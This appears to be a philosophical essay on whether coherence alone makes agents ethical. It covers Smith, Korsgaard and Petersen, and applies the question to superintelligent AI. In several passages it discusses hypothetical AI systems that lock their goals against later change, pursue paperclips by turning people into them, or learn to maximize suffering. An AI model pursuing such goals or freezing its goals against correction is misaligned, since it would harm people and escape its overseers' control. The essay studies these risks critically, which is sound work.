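Smith uses a theory of value to extend his argument from ideal agents to everyone else. The good relative to an agent is whatever the agent's ideal counterpart would desire for its own sake. If all ideal counterparts want to help and not interfere, everyone has a reason to do so, and Smith thinks these reasons closely resemble ordinary morality. In one of his examples, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but stays at home because he doesn't feel like going. He has given her a false belief, and she has spent her evening acting on a desire she had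 no chance of realizing. In another, a father fails to help his daughter develop the capacities she will need, because he teaches her that books are useless and that she should trust nobody outside the family.

### The agent who lays traps for her later self

Smith supports the sixth step with the example of an agent who wants something to be the case later, whether or not she will still want it then. She lays traps to frustrate any contrary desire her future self may acquire. He compares her with an agent who doesn't care that she will lose the capacity to realize her desires, and with one who wants to lose it. He considers all three less than ideal because they are not doing what they can now to be ideal later.

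Goal-content integrity, however, supports laying the trap, since the trap-layer's later self might otherwise work against what she wants now. Hortense's hired thugs and the contract the left-wing nobleman signs at 20 are both traps of this kind.

Suppose a woman of 30 owns a wood and wants it to stay wild forever. She suspects that by 50 she may want to build a house there, so she signs a covenant that forbids building. If she does come to want the house, one of her desires must fail, because the wood cannot stay wild with a house in it. Smith would side with the woman at 50, whose earlier self is stopping her from acting on her desire, while goal-content integrity favours the woman at 30.

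"Coherence over time" can mean either of two demands here. One is that an agent keep its goals, so that it later continues what it began. The other is that it keep its capacities free, so that it can later find out what is true and act on whatever it then wants. The woman can meet either demand without the other, or both.

| What happens | Does her goal at 30 prevail? | Can she act at 50 on what she then wants? |
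|---|---|---|
| She signs the covenant and later wants a house | Yes | No |
| She signs nothing and later wants a house | No | Yes |
| She makes sure that she never comes to want a house | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for an agent that can rewrite itself. Smith objects to frustrating later desires, but an agent that freezes its goals will have no contrary desires to frustrate. The woman choosing between $100 and $110 could get the larger payment by freezing her weights on day 0 or by locking the $100 away where she could not reach it on day 30, but only the lock would frustrate a desire she has later. Smith wants to protect the capacity to realize one's desires, whatever they are. An agent with fixed desires can still have that capacity, which is a reply to the objection that fixing one's desires in advance is itself a kind of interference.

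Keeping one's capacities free is also different from time consistency. If the woman still loves the wild wood at 50, she has been time-consistent and the covenant has never stopped her from doing anything. Smith would still call her less than ideal at 30, because she was prepared to interfere with a later self who disagreed. Smith also wrote in 2024 that ideal agents may choose to live very differently at earlier and later times. Such an agent might abandon an old plan without having learned anything new, so it can be ideal by Smith's standard but time-inconsistent.

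Smith's ideal agent protects its later desires only if realizing them would not interfere with anyone's capacities. Odysseus may therefore have himself tied to the mast, since steering towards the Sirens would kill him. The saver is a harder case because one more indulgence does no harm to her capacities, but poverty in old age might.

The desires to help and not interfere can also conflict. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, describes someone who decides to take a drug that may impair their reasoning. Stopping them would interfere with what they want now, but standing by would fail to help them keep their capacities. In a milder example, Davis has heard that learning econometrics would greatly improve his ability to know the world, but he strongly desires not to spend a summer on it. He argues that non-interference should take priority in such conflicts.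 He grants that the drug case could not arise among ideal agents, who would have a dominant desire not to impair themselves.

### Missiles and unfinished tasks

The fifth step requires an ideal agent to do what it can to stay ideal. Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism*, objects that things do not generally have to preserve themselves to be good of their kind. A good missile, for example, destroys itself to accomplish its aim. Bukoski argues that unless Smith can explain why agents are different, Smith has merely chosen the description of agency that makes moral requirements easiest to derive.

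Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that even a missile's parts must last until they have done their job, as its heat-seeking system must until it has guided the missile to the target. She argues that an agent's capacities must last indefinitely because their job is never done. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kieran Setiya between activities that one can complete and activities that one can only stop. Telling a joke is complete after the punchline, whereas spending time with friends can stop but has no point at which it is complete.

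Lindeman points out that people's final desires are for things like caring for their families, acquiring knowledge and staying healthy, which no one ever completes. Realizing a desire may look more like telling a joke, which does have an end, because eating a peach ends the desire for one. But a person who stops pursuing a final desire has not finished, and it makes no sense to ask how close she came.

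This explains well why people should look after their capacities, but it is less convincing for an agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay once. After the count, the agent has no further use for its capacities. One could answer that agency is for realizing any desires an agent might have, and that this task has no end, but this again judges the sand-counter by desires it doesn't have.

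Lindeman also allows that an agent's capacities may bring about their own destruction, because ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse. The sand-counter could then switch itself off after the count and still have been a good agent. At most, the fifth step would show that it shouldn't carry on in a damaged state.

Her reply doesn't settle the dispute over the wood either. If the woman's task as an agent is to realize her desires throughout her life, that task includes both her desire at 30 and her desire at 50. She has a reason to remain capable of acting, but the covenant leaves her able to do almost anything except build that house. Bukoski's objection is therefore much weaker against the argument for preserving one's capacities, but the argument against laying traps still requires a reason to put the later desire first.

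### From a later self to other people

In the last step of his argument, Smith infers how an agent must treat other agents from how it must treat its own future self. He defended this inference in 2013 by arguing that an agent directly controls its present beliefs and desires by exercising its rational capacities, but has no such control over its later ones or those of other people. He concluded from this symmetry that there is no deep difference between an agent's relationship to its later self and its relationship to others.

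Bukoski replies that Smith has not shown that an agent's relationship to her later self is like her relationship to other people in every way that matters. Her later self is the same person, or at least continuous with her, and other people are not. Unless Smith explains why this difference is irrelevant, the symmetry is either unmotivated or assumes the moral impartiality that he hopes to derive. This is a serious problem for the 2013 version, because an agent can lack direct control over two people's desires without being committed to caring equally about both.

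Davis quotes a related argument from 2011, in which Smith says that agents rely on others not to interfere with them, just as they rely on themselves. On this argument, an agent that wanted not to interfere with itself, but had no such concern for other agents, would draw an arbitrary distinction. This charge of arbitrariness raises the same difficulty as in the case of the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays, because someone has to judge which differences matter. An egoist will say it matters a great deal whether a future life is her own.

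Lindeman thinks Smith can do without a general symmetry because agents depend on one another. They need other people to provide some of the resources they act with and to leave them free to act. Someone who sabotages a medical student's education may one day need the doctor she would have become. Nobody can be sure whom they will need in the future, and in principle it could be anyone. An agent that wants to protect everyone's capacities is therefore better prepared than one that wants to protect only its own and helps others when it sees an advantage.

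Smith admits that you will almost certainly never depend on most of the people in the world, but takes the requirement to be very strict. As far as it can control this, an ideal agent must have anything it might possibly need to stay ideal, however unlikely the need.

A requirement this strict also counts against her conclusion, because a person you help may later use their capacities against you. Lindeman mentions this problem in a note and suggests that Smith's restriction to what is possible may solve it. But if a remote chance of needing a stranger is enough to require a desire to help him, a remote chance that he will become an enemy seems enough to require a desire to disable him. An agent would have to weigh these possibilities against each other, and the result would depend on its strength and its neighbours. Dependence gives most people a good reason to help others and not interfere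 with them most of the time, but it does not show that every ideal agent would want this for its own sake.

Bukoski also accuses Smith of using "ideal agent" in two senses. One is an excellent specimen of the kind "agent", and the other is a fully rational version of a particular person, where that version's desires determine what the person has reason to do. Even if the excellent specimen must want to help others, it doesn't follow that the fully rational version does.

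Lindeman answers that a fully rational person must not depend on luck for true beliefs about what is desirable. Without a desire to protect her own judgement, she might at any time undermine it for something else she wanted. This gives the novelist a convincing reason to want the truth about her book. Whether it also gives her a reason to protect strangers depends on the disputed step from self to others.

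Lindeman is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds in the end. She does not defend his claim that the function of agents is to realize their desires, or his theory that reasons depend on the desires of ideal counterparts.

### Coherent people who want different things

*Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) describes a stronger view of coherence among desires that Smith once held, in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. On that view, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberates so well that its desires form a completely coherent and unified set. Smith claimed that all such agents would want the same things to be done in the same circumstances.

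By 2024 Smith had concluded that his argument for this failed, because a general, coherent and unified set of desires can still be idiosyncratic. In 1994 he had hoped that moral argument would remove such idiosyncrasies, as people adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fitted together.

His counterexample involves two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are both excellent at this kind of reasoning. Each considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants what is best for everyone overall, and Shcanlon a contractualist, whose morality rests on principles that people could justify to one another. We couldn't say which of them began from better premises without already knowing what is worth wanting, which their reasoning was supposed to tell us. Smith had earlier blamed such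 disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not identify either without assuming an answer.

This is an important concession, because Smith had hoped to derive common ends from coherence. If two people's desires can be equally coherent and still differ, an agent that revises its desires only to make them coherent may end up with either set, depending on where it starts. Smith still believes that all ideal agents share some ends. He now derives these ends from the nature of agency, as he had begun to do by 2013, and puts more weight on how easily something could disrupt an agent's success.

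### The later argument from robustness

In the 2024 paper, Smith compares theories of the ideal agent by how little they assume and how robustly the agents they describe do what they have most reason to do. He first makes the Humean theory as strong as he can. Its ideal agent has coherent desires, knows the means to its ends, and has self-control. This self-control could be something as simple as a habit of pinching oneself whenever one is about to act irrationally, if the pain restores the right desire.

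An agent like this can still fail easily. What it wants now for the future may conflict with what it wants when that future arrives, and other agents may interfere. A Humean can describe a world where the agent's desires at different times happen to harmonize and its neighbours are friendly, weaker than it is, or too far away to interfere. But if any of these conditions changed, the agent might no longer do what it had most reason to do.

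Smith proposes that ideal agents must want to help and not interfere, and that lacking these desires is a fault. If an ideal agent lost one of them, it could recognize the fault and use its self-control to correct it. Its neighbours could correct themselves in the same way, so the agent would be safer from them as well as from itself.

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) describes these dangers as two kinds of vulnerability. An agent is vulnerable to its earlier self if it can think clearly today only because it happened not to want to deceive itself yesterday. It is vulnerable to other agents if it succeeds only because they happen not to want to stop it. Smith concludes that an agent can be ideal only among other ideal agents.

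Many agents that can rewrite themselves could deal with the first vulnerability without the desires that Smith proposes. Such an agent can make its desires harmonize over time by freezing its goals, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to keep its beliefs accurate and its skills intact. An agent that wants to be stupid is an exception. Smith could reply that the other agents are safe only because they happen not to have such a goal, but this is a much smaller weakness than the one he finds in the Humean agent.

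The argument has a larger gap where it appeals to our vulnerability to others. My safety depends on whether you want to interfere with me, and my desire not to interfere with you does little to protect me. If all my neighbours were ideal and I alone lacked that desire, I might be as safe as any of them. Smith himself mentions parasites as a kind with its own standard of success, by which a good parasite gets plenty of nourishment from its host. A parasite is more secure if its rivals leave it alone, but it does not follow that a good parasite wants to leave them alone.

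Smith closes this gap by including good company in the definition of an ideal agent, so that all ideal agents must have the desires that keep the others safe. But this builds concern for others into the standard, and that concern still needs the justification Bukoski asked for. Smith acknowledges in the 2024 paper that he has not shown his conception of an ideal agent to be the best one.

Smith has also changed how much weight he gives the shared desires. In 2013 he held that an ideal agent's desires to help and not interfere override anything else it happens to want. In the later papers, an agent has reasons to help, reasons not to interfere, and reasons to do whatever else it wants, and must weigh them against one another. Smith says their weights are vague. On his view, the best guide is to choose the option whose mix of the three most resembles the mix in a world where everyone is ideal,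 and people may need social rules to settle the rest.

An ideal agent's other desires remain as arbitrary as Hume thought. Smith no longer objects to this, because he thinks it leaves people free to choose how to live. So even if his argument works, an ideal agent that wanted paperclips could go on wanting them. It would also have to give weight to other agents' capacities, but it would sometimes have more reason to make paperclips than to help someone.

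## Korsgaard and Petersen on unity over time and concern for others

Smith assumes an agent that already has desires and asks what would make it a good agent. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, asks what turns a collection of desires into a single agent. She answers that an agent unifies itself by acting on principles. She thinks that anyone who acts is therefore committed to a kind of unity, and that this commitment leads to morality. Petersen uses a related idea to argue that a superintelligent AI might turn out to be ethical even if nobody programmed it to be.

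### How an agent makes itself one

Korsgaard (2008, first published 1999) contrasts two pictures of the mind in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*. In the one she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are forces that struggle for control. In the one she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the offices of a state. On this second picture, a movement counts as a person's action if it comes from the whole arrangement, not merely from a force inside her.

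In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution*, Garnett (2011) explains the comparison with a political example. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, one citizen has given an opinion, but if the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role.

Korsgaard thinks that people need such an arrangement because they can reflect. A hungry dog eats the food it sees, but a hungry woman who sees a cake in a shop window can notice that she wants it and ask whether that is a reason to buy it. Being hungry doesn't settle the question, so she needs a principle for choosing. She must also regard the principle as her own, because otherwise it would be one more force inside her, and she would only be watching to see which force was strongest.

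Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, compares a requirement that only forbids certain combinations of attitudes to a recipe nobody could cook from, whose only instruction is either to add salt or to have put in black olives earlier by mistake. In her view, rational principles guide someone who is trying to work out what to do, and reasons get their force from laws that the agent gives itself. This gives reflection a more active role than a structural filter has, but she still has to show that an agent must give itself one law rather than another.

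### Willing for this occasion only

Suppose the woman buys the cake because she is hungry. If she treats her hunger as a reason, she must accept that it would be a reason again tomorrow in the same circumstances. She can allow for exceptions she hasn't thought of, such as learning that the cake contains something she is allergic to. Korsgaard calls such a principle "provisionally universal".

Now suppose the woman acts on her hunger just this once and has no view about similar occasions. Korsgaard calls this particularistic willing and argues that it is impossible, because without a principle that extends beyond her present desire, nothing distinguishes the woman from that desire. She would be whichever impulse she had at the time, and no lasting agent would choose between her impulses.

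Garnett doubts that only a principle can make a choice the woman's own. She might have a desire about her desires, such as wanting her hunger to win out over her thrift, and feel that this desire is truly hers. Korsgaard could reply that the woman can step back from that desire too and see it as just another force, but the woman can do the same with a principle.

He also describes a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother decides that the better reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, but she cannot bring herself to sign the papers. She sides with her desire to keep this child. She needn't have any view about what other mothers should do, or what she would do with another child. Her choice expresses her character, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't count as her action.

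Korsgaard may still be right that a being that made every choice in this way would have little unity. It could not plan, because nothing it decided today would bear on its choices tomorrow. But an agent can avoid this by adopting almost any principle. Both "make paperclips whenever possible" and "do whatever I most want at the moment" apply to every similar case.

An agent can even have a universal principle and still be time-inconsistent. The woman choosing between $100 and $110 treats like cases alike, because she applies the same formula every day, but applying it leads her to overturn her own plan.

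### Better and worse unity

Korsgaard also needs a richer idea of unity to explain how people can act badly. If acting simply means following rational principles, it seems that nobody could. She replies that a bad action is a defective action, just as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. On her view, an agent with worse principles is less unified than one with better principles.

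Following Plato, Korsgaard describes characters governed by honour, by prudence, by whichever desire is strongest, by a single obsession, and by justice. She thinks only the just person will remain unified whatever happens. Her example of someone governed by his strongest desire is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a bookshop to look at a book, but a friend invites him to a bar before he finds it. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having his beer, and his head hurts too much for him to study.

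Garnett replies that Jeremy has followed his principle all evening, since he has always done what he most wanted to do. He has achieved very little, but the same could happen to a just person. If the book had been a rare present for Jeremy's father, and Jeremy had hoped to win the friend's affections, he could have had good reasons for each change of plan and still have ended up with nothing.

The character Plato calls the tyrant is directly relevant to the paperclip maximizer. He is obsessed with a single end, such as power, and lets nothing distract him. Korsgaard considers him even less unified than Jeremy, although he never abandons a plan and his later selves want what he wants now.

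Garnett argues that Korsgaard must find a single kind of unity that morality provides best and that every agent, as an agent, has to aim at. Things can be unified in one way and not in another. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house so that its parts would clash, and republics divide power on purpose, but that doesn't make the house defective as a house or the republics' constitutions defective. A tyrant may lack the harmony of a just person's mind, but he has all the unity he needs to plan and act.

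### From one's own humanity to other people's

Korsgaard distinguishes two laws that Kant's readers often treat as one. The categorical imperative, in her usage, requires agents to act only on principles they can will as universal laws. The moral law requires them to act only on principles that all rational beings could act on together in a workable system of cooperation. She accepts that the first does not establish the second, because an agent's law might cover only the desire of the moment, the interests of its own life, or all rational beings.

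To get further, Korsgaard starts from practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as parent, citizen or friend. These identities give people reasons to act. A psychiatrist, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because of what it means to be a psychiatrist. A person could stop valuing any one of her identities, but if she valued none of them she would have no reasons at all. She needs reasons because she is human, which for Korsgaard means having to reflect on her desires before she acts. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who takes any reason seriously must value her own humanity, since all her reasons depend on it.

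| Step | What the agent must do | Structure or content |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Choose among its desires by some principle | Structure |
| Universality | Apply the principle in all similar cases | Structure, given a view of which cases are similar |
| Practical identity | Value itself under some description | Structure, since the description is left open |
| Its own humanity | Value its own reflective nature for its own sake | Content |
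| Other people's humanity | Treat their reasons as reasons for it too | Content |

Korsgaard first introduces a definite end when she claims that an agent must value its own humanity. This is doubtful, because the source of a value need not be valuable. A thirsty man values water because of his thirst, but he may wish he weren't thirsty. A paperclip maximizer could likewise recognize that it would have no reasons if it could not reflect, yet protect that ability only as a means to making paperclips.

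Korsgaard would say that the paperclips matter only because the maximizer has given them value, so it must regard itself as valuable too. But the maximizer can want paperclips without any theory of why they matter. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* raises a related objection, that her search for the source of reasons does not show that people act wrongly when they let something other than their own principles govern them.

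Another gap separates valuing one's own humanity from valuing other people's. If a woman values her own humanity, consistency requires her to admit that a stranger's humanity gives him reasons, just as hers does for her. But she can admit this and still ignore his reasons. Korsgaard agrees that consistency does not force people to share one another's reasons. Smith faced the same difficulty when he called it arbitrary for an agent to protect only its own capacities.

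### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, objected to Korsgaard with the example of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. As Petersen reports the objection, it seems that Caligula could be thoroughly coherent and still seek as much suffering in the world as he can get.

This Caligula can meet every structural demand considered so far. He applies his principle in all similar cases, plans years ahead and never changes his mind. He approves only successors who would continue his work. He would be glad if everyone adopted his principle. He can also count his own suffering towards the total, so he makes no exception for himself.

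Suppose one agent wants as much suffering as possible, another wants as little as possible, and both rank the same ten outcomes. One ranking is the reverse of the other, so if one has no cycles, neither does the other. If one agent keeps the same ranking over time, the other can too. A test of how preferences fit together will therefore give both agents the same result.

The same difficulty arises for respectable moral theories. Korsgaard rejects consequentialism, the view that the rightness of actions depends on their results. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) questions her reasons and asks why a unified agent could not be a consequentialist. If a unified agent could be one, Korsgaard's account of agency would not even settle which of the leading moral theories is correct.

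Sharon Street, who invented Hortense and Indy, accepts that a coherent Caligula is possible. Like Korsgaard, she is a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, if there are any, do not depend on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. According to Schwartz and Velasco's *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (2018), Street's central idea is an agent's practical point of view and what follows from it. Korsgaard is a Kantian constructivist because she thinks some moral conclusions follow from every such point of view. Street is a Humean constructivist because she thinks none do, and that what an agent has reason to do depends on the values it happens to start with.

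Caligula can still make mistakes by Street's standard. If he spares a prisoner because he wrongly expects this to cause more suffering, he has acted against his own reasons. Reflection could correct his error, but that would make him more effective at causing suffering. Street's view implies that he might have no reason to stop himself, though other people can still have excellent reasons to stop him.

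### Reasons that people share

Korsgaard's best reply is that reasons are public, so one person's reasons can have force for others. Suppose two armed men want the same object. If reasons are private, each can apply his principle universally by thinking that he has a reason to shoot the other and the other has a reason to shoot him. Each will then conclude he had better shoot first. If reasons are public, each man's reason for wanting to live also counts for the other.

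One of Korsgaard's arguments for public reasons comes from ordinary conversation. A student asks to see a teacher, who has a letter to finish, and they agree to meet at three the next day. Korsgaard thinks they have reasoned together and reached a single decision. If reasons were private, each would have to keep consulting their own reasons and announcing a result until the two results happened to match. She compares reasons to the meanings of words, which Ludwig Wittgenstein argued could not, in principle, be private. People find it almost impossible to hear their own language as mere noise, and Korsgaard thinks it is similarly hard to give another person's objection no weight at all.

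Suppose a victim asks her tormentor how he would like it if someone did this to him. He realizes that he would resent it and would think that the other person had a reason to stop. In thinking this, he sees himself as one person among others. According to Korsgaard, he must then accept that his victim's objection gives him a reason to stop.

This may move an ordinary bully, who wants special treatment for himself, but Caligula wants none. He can answer that he would hate to be tortured and that this would be another reason to torture him. He understands his victim's words and knows exactly what she wants, but this gives him no reason to give it to her, just as understanding why an opponent wants to win gives a chess player no reason to lose.

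Caligula can accept that reasons are public, because he may think that everyone has a reason to increase suffering. To rule him out, Korsgaard needs the more specific claim that each person's objection to being hurt counts as a reason for everyone else. That is a premise about what people owe one another. Most people accept it, but someone could reject it without being inconsistent.

Korsgaard's book also defends public reasons by appealing to unity over time. She uses Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman, a young socialist who expects his politics to change. Like the left-wing nobleman in Hedden's example, he therefore signs away a future inheritance. His land will go to the peasants unless his wife revokes the contract, and he makes her promise not to, even if he begs her.

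Korsgaard says that the nobleman is at war with himself because he treats his later reasons as obstacles rather than as reasons. To be one agent over time, he has to let the reasons of his past and future selves have force for him now. In her words, "shared normative force is the glue that holds an agent together". She thinks that if reasons must carry over from one time of life to another, they cannot be private.

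Garnett answers with a different nobleman, who believes that every nobleman has a duty to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This duty gives him a private reason, since it doesn't require him to help anyone else's serfs. But it applies to him at every age, so he can judge that his older self will be wrong to keep the land. He therefore has a standard for his whole life without having any reason to share other people's aims. Garnett adds that even a perfectly virtuous woman should take precautions against her later self if she has good evidence that she will become corrupt.

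A paperclip maximizer with a fixed goal doesn't need public reasons either. Its later selves will want what it wants now, so it can treat their reasons as its own without having to respect someone who disagrees. The Russian nobleman does disagree with his later self, and if his later reasons count now, he must decide how much weight to give them. He might give away half the land, or two-thirds. The need for unity doesn't determine which, just as it doesn't determine how much weight each of an agent's conflicting selves should get when they try to compromise.

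### Petersen's argument about superintelligence

Petersen considers Korsgaard's argument highly controversial and does not rely on it. He argues instead that a superintelligence would have certain beliefs about persons, and that reasoning coherently from them would be enough to make it behave ethically.

Petersen begins by arguing that goals are hard to specify. An instruction to maximize paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether something still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the AI has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its goal is.

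Petersen explains how an AI could learn a final goal by drawing on specificationism, the view that people can reason about an end by making a vague version of it more definite. For example, when Scrooge gives up hoarding money for good cheer, he may be working out what happiness involves. Learning a final goal seems impossible because if an AI changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's standard is overall coherence among goals and beliefs, which Petersen thinks is too formal to count as a goal itself.

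He finds a similar process in a design that Bostrom favours. The AI estimates how likely each of many possible utility functions is to be the right one, then maximizes their average weighted by those probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that only usable paperclips count and a 40 per cent chance that useless ones count too. One plan would make 1,000 usable clips, and another would make 10,000 useless ones.

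| Chance that only usable clips count | Score for 1,000 usable clips | Score for 10,000 useless clips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 500 |

The AI will make useless clips until it is more than 90 per cent sure that they don't count. Learning more about its goal can therefore completely change what it does.

Petersen next argues that a coherent agent must coordinate with its future selves. He uses Hortense here because she breaks Bostrom's rule of goal-content integrity. But an AI's future selves may be hard to identify, because software can copy itself, exchange memories and redesign its personality. Bostrom suggests it may sometimes be better to tell such systems apart by their goals, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. Petersen infers that the AI will see no real difference between a future self that carries out its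 plan and a descendant that does.

Petersen then extends the argument to the AI's past. Just as the AI directs its successors towards its goals, it will see that its predecessors, including the people who designed it, directed it towards theirs. It can work out why its designers wanted paperclips, and will conclude that they wanted useful ones.

One objection is that the AI's designer might want to turn everyone into paperclips. Petersen replies that the designer has predecessors too, and that the AI will see no sharp line between her goals and those of other people. It will have to fit all these conflicting goals together as coherently as it can. He thinks that reasoning about everyone's goals in this way is plausibly ethical reasoning. Because the argument depends on several uncertain claims, he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

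### What the AI would need besides coherence

Goal-content integrity supports only the half of Petersen's argument in which an AI passes its own goal on to its successors. Adopting its predecessors' goals helps the AI only if it already wants what they wanted or is designed to learn its goal from them. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but someone who uses contraception needn't think she has misunderstood her own goals.

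Petersen's point about personal identity is stronger against selfishness. A common objection to treating other people like one's future self is that a person later benefits from sacrifices she makes for her own future, but not from those she makes for a stranger. This objection requires a clear line between oneself and others. If an AI made two copies of itself and deleted the original, it would be unclear which copy, if either, could receive the original's later benefit.

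But a paperclip maximizer isn't selfish. It wants there to be paperclips, whoever makes them, and cares about its own survival only as a means. If it came to believe there was no deep difference between itself and a human being, it would have no less reason to turn both into paperclips. Even a selfish agent that saw no sharp line between itself and others could respond by caring less about its own future instead of more about others.

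Petersen could reply that this treats the maximizer's goal as settled, while an AI still learning its goal has only a collection of possible goals to reconcile. But the AI would still need to know whose goals to include and how much each should count. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) illustrates the problem of weights with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines that Raiffa scored Harvard 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9.

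| Weights for research, comfort and culture | Harvard | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 67 | 61 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 61 | 69 |

Both sets of weights produce a clear ranking. Petersen thinks one answer may really be better for Raiffa, because the three scores all bear on something further, such as his happiness. An AI that combines different people's goals cannot assume that those people share such a further goal. If it gives everyone equal weight, it relies on a principle of fairness as well as on coherence.

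Petersen also admits that his original argument does not cover simple goals. If a programmer specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and range of sizes exactly, an AI that wanted as many of these paperclips as possible would have nothing left to learn about its goal, and he says people would then "still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, because the many means it would need might make the goal more complex. But he pointed out in 2020 that a system that behaves as if it valued paperclips above everything would be just as dangerous if philosophers decided it had no real values.

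In the 2020 paper, Petersen calls the comfort his earlier argument offered "pretty cold". He still thinks that an AI could learn a complex goal by seeking coherence, but says that it would also need some aims to make coherent. He proposes giving it many simple ones. Designers who wanted it to care about human happiness might reward it for signs such as laughter, contented sighs and people's own reports, in the hope that it would work out what these have in common. He warns that the right mixture would be hard to find, and that there might be no second chance if the first attempt failed. An AI rewarded instead for screams and pleas for mercy could work out in the same way that these have suffering in common, and become a coherent Caligula whose goal is to cause it.

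## What the filters leave open, and whether that is selection

Petersen's AI would be equally coherent whether it came to care about happiness or about suffering. A short proof shows that the same is true of most pairs of goals under decision theorists' tests of coherence.

### Swapping the outcomes

The usual axioms of expected utility are rules about how an agent ranks outcomes and gambles, and they don't mention any particular outcome. Completeness rules out gaps like Abraham's, and transitivity rules out cycles like Alex's. Independence requires, for example, that an agent that prefers paperclips to staples also prefer a coin toss between paperclips and human welfare to one between staples and human welfare. Continuity requires that if an agent ranks three outcomes from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

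Suppose an agent gives a utility of 1 to a world full of paperclips, 0.5 to a world full of staples and 0 to human welfare, and ranks gambles by their expected utility. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Each row below describes an agent with one of the six possible assignments of these utilities to the three outcomes. Each agent chooses between staples for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of paperclips and a 40 per cent chance of human welfare.

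| Paperclips | Staples | Human welfare | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Gamble |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Staples |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Staples |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | Gamble |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Staples |

All six agents satisfy the axioms. If one of the swapped agents had a cycle in its preferences, undoing the swap would produce a cycle in the first agent's preferences, and the first agent has none. The same argument works for the other axioms and for any test that doesn't refer to specific outcomes. Time consistency is one of these tests, so an agent rewarded for theorems passes it whenever an otherwise identical agent rewarded for paperclips would.

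A structural test of this kind accepts or rejects goals in whole families. Ten different utilities can be matched to ten outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, and either all of them pass or none does. The test can single out one goal only if swapping the outcomes leaves that goal unchanged, which is true only of complete indifference, where the agent values every outcome equally.

Smith and Korsgaard avoid this result because their standards require an agent to care about particular things, such as other agents' capacities or its own humanity. They therefore need premises beyond coherence in this sense.

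Building an agent with the swapped preferences is a further problem. Armstrong points out that this is trivial if a program stores its utility function separately, since a programmer can replace the function. Neural networks and people don't work like this, so he looks for other ways to give an agent an arbitrary goal. One is to take an agent whose strongest goal is to survive and add a simple program that will erase the agent unless it works towards the chosen goal.

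### Goals that mention the agent

The symmetry fails when outcomes include facts about the agent itself. Suppose one agent wants to keep to its plans, and a second agent, with the outcomes swapped, wants to overturn its plans. Only the first can be time-consistent, because whatever the second plans, it will later want to do something else. Time consistency therefore excludes the second agent's goal because of its content.

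A desire to be intelligent and a desire to be stupid can both satisfy the axioms, but only the second undermines the agent's ability to plan. Armstrong therefore excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence. Arbital also makes an exception for goals that require a particular way of thinking, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

Swapping outcomes can also change how hard a goal is to achieve. Arbital gives the example of wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. An agent could rank this above everything else without having cyclic preferences, but it could never succeed. For more ordinary goals, Arbital imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty figuring out how to make paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake need not have any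 either. This makes it plausible that goals with very different contents are workable, but it doesn't guarantee that every swap turns one workable goal into another.

### Successors with any goal

An agent with coherent preferences might still change them when it rewrites itself. Researchers study this problem with "tiling" agents. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it.

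In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that must prove their actions will meet some criterion, which can be almost any goal. In logic, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. An agent that wants proof that its successor's reasoning is sound may therefore have to give the successor a weaker system than its own, and that successor will face the same problem. The difficulty is the same whether the agent wants paperclips or human welfare. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports that certain agents of this kind can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment.

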